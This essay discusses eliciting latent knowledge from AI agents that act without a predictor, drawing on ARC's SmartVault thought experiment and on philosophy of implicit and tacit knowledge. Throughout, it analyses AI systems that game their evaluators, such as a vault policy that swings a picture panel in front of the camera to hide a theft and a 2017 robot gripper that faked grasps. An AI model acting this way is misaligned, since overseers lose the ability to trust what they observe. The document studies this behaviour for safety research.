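# Implicit knowledge in AI agents trained end to end without a predictor

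## Agents that predict, agents that only act, and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and outputs actions, such as a program that plays a video game from the screen or a robot arm that works from camera images. Some agents contain a component trained to forecast the consequences of possible actions, and they act on its forecasts. Agents without such a component are trained only to act, through rewards for good outcomes or examples to copy. Anything such an agent has learned about the consequences of its actions is implicit in how it acts.

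People who oversee a capable agent want to know what it knows about those consequences, especially where they cannot check for themselves. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, posed this as a research problem and named it eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The problem is how to train a system to report honestly what it knows but does not output. ARC posed it for an agent with a forecasting component. It is much less clear what the problem means for an agent without one. The two kinds of agent differ first in how engineers build and train them.

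### Predicting and acting

Suppose an agent guards a room that it sees through a camera, and controls the doors, the lights and an alarm. One way to build this agent is around a predictor, a network that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. Engineers train the predictor on recordings, adjusting the network to reduce the difference between the predicted footage and what the camera really showed. To choose actions, a search procedure runs many candidate plans through the predictor and picks the one whose predicted footage looks best. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from reward, this design is called "model-based".

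The alternative is to train a policy and let it act alone. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from the history of an interaction to a distribution over actions, written π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the history h and the task g. The network takes in camera images and outputs a command to the doors, without searching among possible plans. Such learning is "model-free" if it works directly from experience, without building a predictive model of how the environment responds. It is end to end if the engineers adjust the whole network at once, from image to command.

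The simplest way to train a policy by reward is the policy-gradient update. The agent runs through an episode, picking actions at random according to its current probabilities, and at the end receives a total reward R. Then all the weights in the network, written θ, move a little:

θ ← θ + α · R · Σₜ ∇θ log π(aₜ | hₜ, g)

The term after the summation sign is the direction to nudge the weights to make the action at step t more probable in that situation, and α sets the size of the nudge. A positive reward makes every action in the episode more likely, and a negative reward makes every one less likely. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score per action and gives "lock the door" and "sound the alarm" a 50% chance each. With α = 0.1, an episode in which it locked the door and earned R = 1 raises the chance of locking to about 52.5%. A reward of −1 would have lowered it to about 47.5%. Training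 consists of a very large number of these nudges.

The formula has no term for how the room responds. The probability of a whole episode is the product of the agent's probability for each action and the world's probability for each response. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum in which only the action terms depend on θ, so the world's terms drop out of the gradient. The physics of the room still affects the result, because it determines which episodes occur and what reward they earn. But the learner never has to estimate that physics, and training never compares the network's output with the next camera image. Two policies that choose the same actions earn the same reward, even if their internal computations differ.

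Many implementations add a second output, a value estimate, which approximates the reward still to come. It steadies the updates, but it forecasts only that one number, not any event. Agents can also be trained without reward. In behaviour cloning, engineers collect demonstrations and raise the probability of the demonstrator's actions, so the training signal again concerns only actions. Zhu's formula maximises the sum of log π over the demonstrated actions, which amounts to the update above with R fixed at 1.

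### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), ARC's report on the problem, describes a guard that uses a predictor. The guard protects a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators. Many of its possible plans are too complicated for any human to follow, but humans can look at the footage that the predictor forecasts for a plan and judge whether it looks good. Another model learns to imitate those judgments, and the search ranks plans by that model's scores.

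A plan can look good on camera and still fail to protect the diamond. One plan might swap the diamond for a fake, and another might leave the camera showing a diamond after a thief has taken it. A search that ranks plans by footage cannot distinguish these from plans that protect the diamond. More cameras would help, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* supports adding them, but it argues against making safety depend on a contest in which people keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from the SmartVault's own AI. It proposes asking the predictor questions instead.

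That only makes sense if the predictor has the answers. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that it does, because it predicts the footage correctly. If it had not "known" of the tampering (the quotation marks are the report's), it could not have predicted what the camera would show once the camera had stopped showing the room. A reader's comment on ARC's announcement of the report restates the argument in terms of functions. The camera maps many different states of the world to the same image, so a system that takes an image and an action and reliably gives the next image must have information about the state that the image lacks.

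Two vaults can produce identical footage when one has a diamond on the pedestal and the other has a photograph of a diamond clipped to the camera lens. If the cameras are turned toward the wall, the first vault's footage shows the wall, while the second's still shows a diamond. A predictor that gets both right must have information about which vault it is predicting, presumably from the actions that led up to that moment. This doesn't establish what form the information takes, and ARC offers only informal criteria for when a system counts as knowing something.

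ARC proposes extracting this information with a reporter, a second output attached to the predictor's internal computation. The reporter would answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Engineers could train it on cases that people fully understand, perhaps with a weak AI at the controls whose attempts at tampering are obvious. They would then hope that the reporter would also answer honestly in the hard cases. But two quite different reporters would do equally well in this training.

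To describe the direct translator and the human simulator, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the probability of each depends on the variables that feed into it. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond among them and answers "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The human simulator ignores nearly all of the predictor's variables and uses the opening footage, the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

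When people judge correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers, so correctly labelled training data can't distinguish them. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistake. When tampering is too good for people to spot, the direct translator reports it, while the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe. ARC worked through a series of training strategies meant to favour the direct translator and found a possible counterexample to each. Christiano still gave perhaps a 50% chance that some strategy works in the worst case.

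### The vault without a predictor

The report discusses other kinds of agent mostly in its footnotes. In note 5, on the search procedure, Christiano and colleagues mention that a more interesting system might also train a value function or a policy, and that in practice they would care about ELK for each of these. In note 65, they write that the problem statement "can be translated almost verbatim to model-free RL agents" (RL stands for reinforcement learning). They extend this to any other system trained by gradient descent that has acquired some "knowledge" that helps it do well in training. The formal statement in their appendix supports this, since it requires a network, a loss function and an added ability to answer questions, and its examples include a loss for reinforcement learning.

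So the problem can still be stated for an agent that only acts, but the argument that made it compelling does not carry over, at least in the same form. That argument was that only knowledge could explain accurate forecasts of footage, and a policy makes no such forecasts. Note 65 adds the condition that the agent has acquired some knowledge, but for a pure policy that is in doubt.

Suppose a pure policy controls the SmartVault, with the same building, diamond and human judges as before. A single network takes in camera images and outputs commands to the actuators. The judges watch the real footage afterwards, and their score is the reward, R. In one training episode, a thief reaches the pedestal, and the actuators, more or less by chance, swing a panel with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The footage looks fine, so the reward is high. The update makes the panel more likely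 to swing in similar situations, and after some thousands of episodes it does so every time.

Something in the network must now respond to thieves at the pedestal, or the panel would not swing at the right moments. The network might also represent that the diamond is gone, or what the camera is about to show, and a policy that handles many kinds of break-in could well need to. But the panel's effect on the footage may have mattered only during training, when good-looking footage earned reward, and training may have left only a tendency to swing the panel when thieves appear.

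A direct translator needs internal variables about the diamond to translate, and a pure policy may have none. The human simulator also lacks the predicted footage it works from, because the policy supplies only the footage so far and the next command. In ARC's design, the overseers can ask about a whole plan before it is chosen, but with a pure policy they can ask about only one action at a time.

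A more modest case has occurred in practice. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on training agents from human judgments, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray describe a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead held its gripper in the camera's line of sight to an object, which looked like a successful grasp. They give this as an example of policies that "trick the evaluators".

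That training did not involve predicting what the camera would show. Christiano, Leike and colleagues described the full method the same year in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It uses two networks. A policy network chooses actions from observations, and a reward network assigns a reward to each observation-action pair. People watch pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and pick the better one. The reward network learns to give higher totals to the clips they pick, and a policy-gradient method adjusts the policy to earn more of that reward. For simulated robots, the policy-gradient method was trust region policy optimisation, which limits how much each update can change the policy.

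The 2017 paper calls the reward network a "predictor" because it predicts which of two clips a person will prefer. The name can mislead, since the network scores what has already happened and doesn't predict what the camera will show if the gripper moves left. The network is also part of the training setup, and the policy can act without it.

OpenAI dealt with the gripper problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. Nobody questioned the agent, and it is hard to see what questioning it would have involved. The evaluators' problem persists in robotics. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) still caution that a closed gripper does not by itself confirm a secure grasp.

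The gripper is a real example, but its behaviour is so simple that something like a reflex to keep the hand on the line between lens and object might explain it. In the invented vault example, the behaviour can be as elaborate and well timed as one likes, so it becomes natural to talk about what the agent knows.

### Agent designs in 2026

Policies trained only on actions are a standard design in robotics. Engineers build a vision-language-action model by taking a network trained on images and text and training it further on recordings of robots at work, so that it maps a camera image and an instruction to actions. *LaLa-World* (2026), a paper on forecasting for robots, names RT-2, OpenVLA and π0.5 as examples and notes that such models predict only actions. On November 10, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the system of that name as Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action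 model.

A system labeled VLA can still make predictions, though. CoT-VLA, for example, generates images of the future as visual goals before it generates actions. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), a study of robot policies, therefore places it among world-action models, which combine control with forecasts.

That family is growing. Nvidia introduced GR00T 2 a day before the Gemini release, and Docca (2026) wrote in *Practice Makes Precise* that world action models let robots anticipate how their actions will change their surroundings. According to the journalist Yi (易, 2026) in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, earlier versions predicted the robot's actions, whereas GR00T 2 predicts actions and future images together. When it pushes a part into a slot, for example, it has to predict both how the arm will move and what will happen once the part makes contact.

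Developers train agents to predict at least as much to make use of more data as to give them foresight. Ordinary video of people at work contains no robot commands, but a model can still learn from it by predicting future frames. Nvidia used about 403,000 hours of such video, and in a controlled comparison the model's progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70% as the amount of human video grew. Zhu adds that an action for a robot arm may consist of seven numbers, while a single image can hold hundreds of thousands, so the network learns far more from each example if it must predict the image too.

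A robot can benefit from learning to forecast during training without making forecasts when it acts. Zhu cites Fast-WAM, which learns actions and future frames jointly, then acts without predicting frames and performs competitively with models that do predict them. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes JoyAI-RA 0.5, in which engineers freeze a trained forecasting model and feed its internal features to the component that chooses actions. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) classes both designs as world-action models, along with models that generate a predicted future.

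Some of these models predict the next image from the history alone and then infer which action would lead to it. Zhu points out that such a prediction averages over whatever behaviour the training data contained. It shows what is likely to come next, but it cannot by itself be used to compare the consequences of opening the door with those of leaving it shut.

Language-model agents begin as text predictors, trained to guess the next token, a word or piece of a word. Zhu shows that when text records an interaction as a sequence of task, observation, action, observation, guessing the next token trains one network both to produce an action that fits the history and to produce the observation that follows that action. So at this stage the network is trained to forecast, though only text. Zhu warns that plausible continuations do not guarantee accurate knowledge of what actions bring about.

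Training on reward comes afterwards, and its update is essentially the policy gradient above, with tokens as actions. Engineers commonly exclude the tokens returned by a tool or web page from the update, so this stage doesn't train the model to predict its environment. Often there is no value estimate either. Group relative policy optimisation, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, samples several answers to the same prompt and replaces R with how far each answer's reward lies above or below the group's average. The finished agent is a policy that grew out of a predictor, and one would have to measure how much of the predictor survives. These models have also begun to control robots. Yi reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120, a set of robot tasks, at 18.56 seconds per inference; the fast version of GR00T 2 needs about 0.124 seconds for an action.

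| Design | What training corrects | Forecast at the moment of acting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor with search | Predicted observations | Yes, one for each candidate plan | ARC's SmartVault |
| Action-only policy | Actions | None | OpenVLA |
| Policy with forecasting in training | Actions and future frames | Not required | Fast-WAM |
| Joint world-action model | Actions and future frames | Yes, along with the action | GR00T 2 |
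| Forecast first, then act | Future images and actions | Yes, as a visual goal | CoT-VLA |
| Language-model agent | Next token, then reward | Only if it writes one out | GPT-6 Astra |

In most of these designs, the system learned to predict at some point in its history, so any puzzle about its implicit knowledge might be resolved by looking for the prediction. That response isn't available for an action-only policy that was never trained to predict. Zhu remarks that even an action policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. If that is right in a strong enough sense, ELK has a target in every competent agent. If it isn't, then when the panel swings in front of the vault's camera, there may be no answer to whether the policy knows that the diamond is gone, and nothing for an honest reporter to report.

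## Explicit, implicit and tacit information

The philosopher Daniel Dennett heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark predicted the rival's play well enough that an opponent could usually use it to chase the queen around the board. Yet Dennett reported that nothing in the program, at any level, meant anything like that. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, used the anecdote to work out how a system can have information without having a symbol for it. The SmartVault policy raises the same question. It behaves as if it knew that the panel hides the theft, but it is unclear in what sense, if any, the network contains that information.

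Cummins is interested in a chess program that brings its queen out without ever forming the goal of doing so. This excludes a less interesting case, in which the program might follow a general rule, "deploy the highest-rated piece", and from it construct the goal "deploy the queen" early in most games. No programmer wrote that goal, but it would exist in memory while the program ran. In the same way, a network might form a forecast that no engineer put there.

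### Information with no symbol for it

Cummins calls information control-implicit when it lies in the order in which a program does things. He imagines a fault-finding program that checks a circuit's capacitors only after verifying the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, the power supply must be fine, though the program may keep no record of this. A chess program could bring its queen out early in a similar way. Perhaps it considers its pieces from the lowest-rated to the highest, and its scoring favours aggressive moves, which suits the middle game. Few opening moves by lesser pieces are aggressive enough to score well, so the program gets to the queen too soon.

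Other information is partly in the world, and Cummins calls it domain-implicit. His example is a set of directions to his house: "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon." The directions contain no address, but a driver who follows them from the right starting point will arrive. If the Chevy is parked elsewhere, the driver may end up in the wrong place. Someone with directions to both Cummins's house and Paul's could not tell from the directions alone whether the two men live in the same place, and would need a map or a drive to find out. In chess, a program might bring its queen out early because strong opponents exploit its poor tactics until only the queen can protect its knights. Early queen deployment is then really the opponents' goal.

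A policy's information about consequences could easily be domain-implicit. Suppose someone paints over the picture on the vault's panel, which the camera can't see until the panel swings. The unchanged network receives the same images as before and swings the panel at the same moment, but the footage now shows a blank board.

Cummins also considers a program that executes the rule "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". The programmer believed that early deployment was a good idea, but Cummins says the program has no such belief and executes the rule much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. The program does, however, represent the positions of the pieces and updates this representation after each move. For Cummins, knowledge or belief requires at least a representation that exists in the running system, serves as a premise in reasoning and can be assessed against evidence.

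A novice whose toaster won't start may reason from the belief that unplugged appliances don't start, while an expert follows the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug". Cummins argues that the belief and the rule differ in content, not just in format, which is why the novice is slower and makes different errors. Unlike the rule, the belief also helps someone who wants to keep the toaster from starting. Likewise, an agent that believed that the panel blocks the camera could keep the panel clear for an inspector who wanted a good view. An agent with only the rule "thief at the pedestal, swing the panel" would need a separate rule for inspectors.

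### Dennett's categories and Kirsh's measure

Dennett drew the lines differently in "Styles of Mental Representation" (1982). In his definition, which Chandler (2000) quotes in *On Being Inexplicit*, a system represents information explicitly if the relevant place in it contains a physical object, such as a formula or string, that has an interpretation, and there is a mechanism for reading it. Information is implicit if the explicit items logically imply it. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "all donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears (Spitzer 2016, *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*).

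Dennett's remaining category is tacit representation, and his example is a pocket calculator. It adds 2 and 2 without looking up any rule, because engineers designed its circuits to conform to arithmetic. Spitzer contrasts this with a calculator that looks up sums in a stored table, which would represent those sums explicitly. Most of what Cummins calls implicit would be tacit in Dennett's scheme.

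Dennett's implicit category is very large because it includes whatever the stored information implies. The rules of chess imply whether White can force a win, but a program that stores the rules may never be able to derive the answer. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, proposed that explicitness depends on how easily a system can use the information. The numeral "7" and the phrase "the cube root of 343" refer to the same number, but a reader has to do some arithmetic to get it from the phrase. Kirsh requires access in constant time, meaning that the effort of retrieving the information stays within a fixed limit. On this view explicitness is relative to the user, so one network might readily use information that another could extract only with many more steps.

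Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, objects to equating explicitness with ease of use. On his view, explicitness should concern what is present in a system at a given moment, not what the system can access. The difference matters for neural networks because much of what they have learned is in their connection weights, and each weight contributes to many items at once. Andy Clark, who extended Kirsh's idea, was willing to call knowledge in the weights explicit if the system could easily use it. Steiner reserves the word for a distinct structure, occurring at a particular time, whose function is to carry a particular content. The structure can be a pattern across many neurons, some of them shared with other patterns, as long as no other content has exactly the same pattern.

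Lewis Smith, a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, applied Dennett's categories to trained networks in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith argued against the idea that a complete list of the features a network represents would describe everything it computes. A chess player may well have a mental picture of the board, but something still has to use that picture to pick a move. Adding explicit representations can't go on forever, so at some point a mechanism has to act without another one to guide it. In Smith's example, DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero prefers a move because a search 200 moves deep favoured it. The program may contain a variable for the decision but nothing that sets out the reasons.

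### What would count as a forecast

These accounts can be combined into a demanding test. A network explicitly represents the forecast that action a will lead to outcome o if it meets four conditions:

1. While the network runs, a distinct pattern of activity occurs whose function is to carry the content "if a, then o". A pattern has this function if training kept it because carrying that content was useful.
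2. The pattern can occur without the action. An agent that compares plans has to register what would follow from plans that it then rejects.
3. Later stages of the network use the pattern as standing for the outcome. If an experimenter swapped in the pattern for a much worse outcome, the network would tend to turn away from a.
4. The pattern can be mistaken. The philosopher Fred Dretske, in a passage that Egan quotes in *How to think about mental content*, considered "the capacity to get things wrong" essential to anything like meaning.

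None of this requires a predictor, because training that corrects only actions could produce such a pattern if the pattern led to better actions. But a lot of competent behaviour fails the test.

A lookup table is the clearest example. If the vault has 20 sensors that each read on or off, a table with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows can list the best action for every combination of readings. The program finds the row that matches the current readings and performs the action listed there. The table represents actions explicitly by both Dennett's and Kirsh's standards, but it doesn't list their consequences. Whoever compiled the table may have simulated the vault in great detail, but recorded only the best action in each row. Someone else, who thought that the panel would trap the thief, could have written the same row.

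A table this good contains knowledge of how the vault works, but only in the sense in which Cummins's directions contain an address. Unlike a table, a real network typically has far fewer weights than there are possible situations, so it must find regularities that cover many rows at once. These could be regularities in how the vault responds or in which action is rewarded, such as "swing the panel whenever anyone is near the pedestal".

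An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. The bend represents the temperature reasonably well, because the manufacturer put the strip there for that purpose, the switch responds to it, and a draught can make it wrong. But nothing in the device represents the fact that the heating will warm the room. If an electrician connects the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake, the air conditioner will make a cold room colder while the strip still registers the temperature correctly, so only the electrician has a false belief about what will happen.

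Spitzer discusses a harder case, which Clark drew from Barbara Webb's research on crickets. A female cricket finds a singing male of her own species without a model of her surroundings, though the task seems to require recognising the song, locating its source and planning a route. Her breathing tube is built to transmit songs at the species' own frequency, and each burst of song makes her turn and move. Since the song repeats, she keeps correcting her course. Clark concluded that the cricket has nothing worth calling an internal representation. Spitzer replies that her body tacitly represents how to find a mate, because it carries that information and natural selection gave it that function. Even if Spitzer is right, no state of the cricket represents what she will find when she arrives.

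### Reasons that only the training process found

The cricket's routine makes sense because songs at that frequency come from males of her species. No cricket needs to represent this reason, and natural selection doesn't represent it either. Dennett calls such a reason a free-floating rationale. It explains why the routine exists, and did so before any biologist stated it. In a passage Chandler quotes, Dennett locates the rationality in the process that produced the mechanism, and says that a mechanism with the right wiring "doesn't need to do any further thinking".

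A trained policy falls somewhere between the queen rule, which at least had a programmer who believed it, and the cricket. The fact that swinging the panel leads to good-looking footage was available to the vault's training process as a correlation between actions and rewards. The update used that correlation but left only a change in the weights. Engineers who kept records of the episodes could work out why the panel swings, even if the finished network has no state that represents the reason. The use of this fact in training is not grounds for saying that the network knows it, just as the cricket's behavior is not grounds for saying that it knows zoology.

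Chandler's definition is broader. An organism tacitly believes that certain circumstances hold if it has a trait that depends on those circumstances to perform its function, and has no state whose function is to switch the trait on only when they hold. If it does have such a state, the belief is explicit. Chandler defines tacit desire similarly, by the result the trait is there to bring about. If training can give a trait a function, as natural selection does, then the vault policy tacitly believes that the panel has a convincing picture on it, and tacitly desires good-looking footage.

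Beliefs about consequences are harder to fit into this scheme. Chandler considers Dretske's example of a rat that has learned to press a lever for food when a red light flashes. On Dretske's account, the rat has internal states for the light and for its hunger but none for the fact that pressing the lever brings food, so that belief has to be tacit. Chandler accommodates it by adding, in a footnote, that an organism also tacitly believes that its behaviour will do what it is for. This makes such beliefs very easy to have. A trained policy would have one about every action that training favoured, and would keep it after someone painted over the picture.

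Chandler concludes that beliefs, even explicit ones, are never internal states. If that is correct, the internal states that a reporter reads are not the policy's beliefs. Cummins accepts that it can be right to describe a system in terms of inexplicit information, but adds that "we are not characterizing what it knows or believes". Cummins's usage is safer for anyone hoping to elicit knowledge, because it doesn't suggest that the system contains something to translate.

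A policy's internal states could also do more than the table's entries without being forecasts. The philosopher Ruth Millikan used the term "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, for signals that describe a situation and direct a response at once. A honeybee's dance, for example, indicates where the nectar is and sends other bees there, without the bees first learning a fact and then deciding what to do about it. Millikan considers such signals more basic than pure descriptions or pure commands, which an animal can use only if it also has a way to combine them.

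In another passage that Chandler quotes, Millikan says that a signal describes the feature whose absence "will guarantee failure for its users". For the bees, that is nectar at the indicated spot. A state in the vault policy that becomes active when a thief reaches the pedestal and drives the panel's motor could work in the same way. It would both describe a thief at the pedestal and direct the panel to swing. One would expect training that corrects only actions to produce states like this, since detecting a thief improves the reward only if it leads to the right action.

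A reporter could translate the descriptive side of such a state and answer honestly that there is a thief at the pedestal. The directive side is harder to translate, because the command might be to run the motor, to cover the lens or to produce good footage, and training favoured the state for having all of these effects. Whichever it is, a command differs from a forecast, since a command to cover the lens would fail if the panel jammed but would not be false, as a forecast would.

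### Definitions that leave representation out

Some definitions of knowledge avoid these difficulties by looking only at what an agent is able to do. One of them uses the vocabulary of decision theory. Let E be the set of possible environments, and let P be the set of policies that an agent could carry out, each of which assigns an action to every environment. A fact is a function φ that sorts the environments by some feature, such as whether the sky is blue. The agent knows the fact if it can always make its behaviour depend on it. More exactly, for any way of picking a policy c(f) from P for each value f of the fact, the combined policy

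e ↦ c(φ(e))(e)

must also be in P. If an agent can press a red button and can press a green one, it knows whether the sky is blue only if it can also press red under a blue sky and green otherwise.

By this definition, the vault policy in the painted-over panel case doesn't know whether the picture is still there. To know, it would have to be able to swing the panel if the picture is there and do something else if it isn't. It can't, because it gets the same images either way.

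The word "could" is a problem in this definition because a finished network carries out exactly one policy. If P has only one member, the condition holds trivially for every fact, so the network would count as knowing everything. The word is more meaningful for a goal-conditioned policy, since each goal selects a different behaviour. The definition also implies that an agent that could take either action a or action b doesn't know which it will take, because it can't carry out the policy "take b if I take a, and otherwise take a".

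In *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) asks what it could mean to say that knowledge is accumulating in a region of a closed physical system. A map stored in a computer as zeros and ones looks nothing like the land it describes, which is a problem for the answer that the region comes to resemble the rest of the system.

Another answer uses mutual information, which measures how much learning the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is far too broad, since even a rock accumulates information about its surroundings as light strikes it. For agents, it also fails to distinguish predicting an outcome from causing it. Suppose a panel swings in half of all episodes, and the camera shows the picture exactly when the panel swings. The internal state that triggers the swing then carries one bit of information about the coming footage because it causes that footage. A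 probe, which is a small model trained to read a chosen fact from a network's activity, could predict the footage perfectly from that state even though the state contains no forecast.

Flint next tries counting only information held in discrete states, such as the bits of a computer. This excludes the rock, but a camera that records constantly would then accumulate more knowledge than a person who watched the same scene and understood it.

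The last proposal is that knowledge accumulates as a system's actions become better fitted to its particular surroundings. Flint rejects this too, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*. Sailors who chart a coastline accumulate knowledge as they draw, even if the chart is lost before anyone uses it. The vault policy is the reverse case. Training has fitted its actions closely to one building, so it satisfies the definition, but it may have no map of that building.

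## Knowing how and knowing that

The vault policy swings its panel almost every time a thief reaches the pedestal, and in ordinary English we might say that it knows how to keep the footage looking good. Philosophers disagree about what kind of knowledge this is. Intellectualists hold that knowing how to do something is a form of knowing that something is the case. If they are right, and the policy really has know-how, then it knows at least one fact that a reporter could report. Anti-intellectualists hold that know-how is a different kind of knowledge, so an agent could have a lot of it without knowing any fact about what its actions do.

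### Ryle's regress

In a 1945 lecture and again in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked intellectualism, the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting a truth about how to act and then following it. But people can also consult truths well or badly. A chess player might think of "control the centre" when the king is in danger. If picking the right maxim required consulting another truth first, and picking that truth required consulting yet another, the player would never move.

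Philosophers have reconstructed the argument in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out a version with three premises:

1. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some fact.
2. Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
3. To use knowledge of a fact, one has to contemplate that fact.

Suppose the player moves a knight. The player uses knowledge of how to move it, which is knowledge of some fact p, and so has to contemplate p. Contemplating p is also something the player does, so it requires knowledge of how to contemplate p. That is knowledge of a further fact q, which the player also has to contemplate, and so on without end. Since people do move knights, at least one premise is false. Ryle rejected the premise that know-how consists in knowing facts.

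The standard reply instead rejects the claim about contemplation. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that people leave rooms automatically. They act on the knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, without formulating that thought or any other. In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson use Ginet's passage to argue that philosophers have wrongly linked automatic action with know-how alone.

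The premise that all action uses know-how is also too broad. In Ryle's example, a clumsy person who trips uses no knowledge of how to tumble, unlike a clown who tumbles on purpose. If the premise covers only intentional actions, the regress stops as soon as someone contemplates a fact unintentionally, as a driver may do when braking at a red light. In *Against Intellectualism*, Noë finds this answer unsatisfactory and thinks a regress argument close to Ryle's succeeds.

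One version of the regress argument drops the reference to intention. A driver who remembers to check the blind spot has done something intelligent, though perhaps not intentional, and using the right piece of knowledge at the right moment seems intelligent in the same way. If every intelligent performance needs know-how to guide it, and know-how is knowledge of facts, the regress starts again. Intellectualists can answer that such a performance is only evidence of know-how and isn't guided by it. This stops the regress, but it means accepting that knowledge doesn't guide everything intelligent that people do.

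In ARC's SmartVault, a search runs each plan through the predictor before choosing one. A pure policy has no such step. But a person leaving a room also uses what they know about the door without a separate act of consulting that knowledge. Engineers therefore can't conclude, just because a policy doesn't search, that it acts without knowing any facts about consequences.

Ryle's other regress argument, adapted from Lewis Carroll, is harder to dismiss. A student understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a further truth, that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion. The student accepts this too and still can't see it. More truths of the same kind won't help, because the student lacks the ability to infer. Likewise, a vault controller could store a million true sentences about panels and lenses and never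 move a motor, unless some mechanism led from the sentences to the commands.

On the usual reading of Ryle, know-how is a set of dispositions to act well in varied circumstances. The vault policy's know-how would then be its tendency to swing the panel, lock the doors and so on at the right times. It would not include any claim, true or false, about consequences.

### A way to do it

Most philosophers sided with Ryle for decades. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in *Knowing how* (2001). *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* quotes their condition for the truth of "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle". There must be some way w, relevant in the context, such that Hannah knows that w is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and she must think of this fact under a "practical mode of presentation".

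Their main argument comes from grammar. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" is true if Mary knows a fact that answers the question of where she could find one. Linguists analyse "knows who", "knows what to do" and similar phrases in the same way. "Knows how to swim" looks like a phrase of the same kind, so it should be true of people who know a fact that answers the question "How could I swim?" Knowing one answer is enough, since a cook who knows only one pasta recipe still knows how to make pasta.

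Other languages complicate this. Russian has an ordinary verb for knowing facts and another verb, *umet'*, which never takes a question or a that-clause. A Russian speaker can say without contradiction that John knows how to play the piano, using the first verb, but doesn't know how to play it, using the second. English may therefore have one phrase for two kinds of knowledge. Intellectualists can reply that the first half of the Russian sentence is about how people in general play the piano, and the second half is about how John himself could.

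Even if the grammatical argument works, it shows only what must be the case if sentences of the form "S knows how to" are true, not whether a network knows how to do anything. Someone who says that the vault policy knows how to fool a camera may be speaking as loosely as someone who says that a thermostat wants the room warmer.

Stanley and Williamson include the condition about practical modes of presentation because knowing the fact doesn't seem to be enough. Brogaard (2012), in *Knowledge-How*, describes Tim, a philosophy professor who studies two books on skiing before a holiday. From them he knows, among other things, that beginners slow down by pointing the tips of their skis together, but he finds on arrival that he can't ski, and learns to only after ten days with an instructor. Stanley and Williamson would say that Tim already had the knowledge in one form, and that he acquired it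 in the practical form during the lessons.

Critics find the practical form obscure, and some suspect that it is the same thing as know-how. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to make it precise by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task down into the smallest operations a given system can perform, plus ways of combining them. A person represents a task practically when they represent it through instructions they can already carry out, so someone who represents swimming this way can swim.

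If this is what a practical representation is, a trained policy looks like a good candidate for having one, because it does little more than turn each situation into commands that its motors can execute. But that makes the critics' suspicion more pressing. Once we have said that the network reliably produces the right commands, it is unclear what we add by saying that it also knows, of this way of producing them, that it is a way to keep the footage looking good.

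### What the known fact leaves out

Suppose that intellectualism is true all the same, and that the vault policy has know-how in the full sense. It then knows a fact of the form "this is a way for me to A", where A is whatever it knows how to do. Such a fact does say something about consequences, because a way to A is something that tends to bring A about. But it needn't say anything about what else the action causes. From

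S knows that w is a way to A

and

w also causes B

it doesn't follow that S knows that w causes B. Plenty of people know how to start a car without knowing that the exhaust contains carbon monoxide. They may know it under as practical a mode of presentation as one likes, and still run the engine in a closed garage.

Intellectualists hold that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that. Their view gives overseers a reason to think that the policy knows a way to keep the footage good, but not that it knows whether the diamond is safe. The policy might keep the footage good in a way that loses the diamond, without knowing that it does. It also might not know what would have happened if it had locked the door.

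It is also hard to say what A is. The philosopher Katherine Hawley imagined Susie, who wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she absent-mindedly taps on the cigarette packet, and the tapping irritates him intensely. Susie can annoy Joe whenever she tries. Yet most people would hesitate to say that she knows how to, since she doesn't realize that the tapping is what annoys him and can't annoy him that way intentionally. Philosophers on both sides of the debate accept that this kind of reliable success falls short of know-how.

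The vault policy may hide thefts in much the way that Susie annoys Joe. Its actions keep thefts from being seen, and would do so in many similar situations. But whether it knows how to hide a theft depends on whether it hides thefts intentionally, under that description, and its success rate doesn't settle this.

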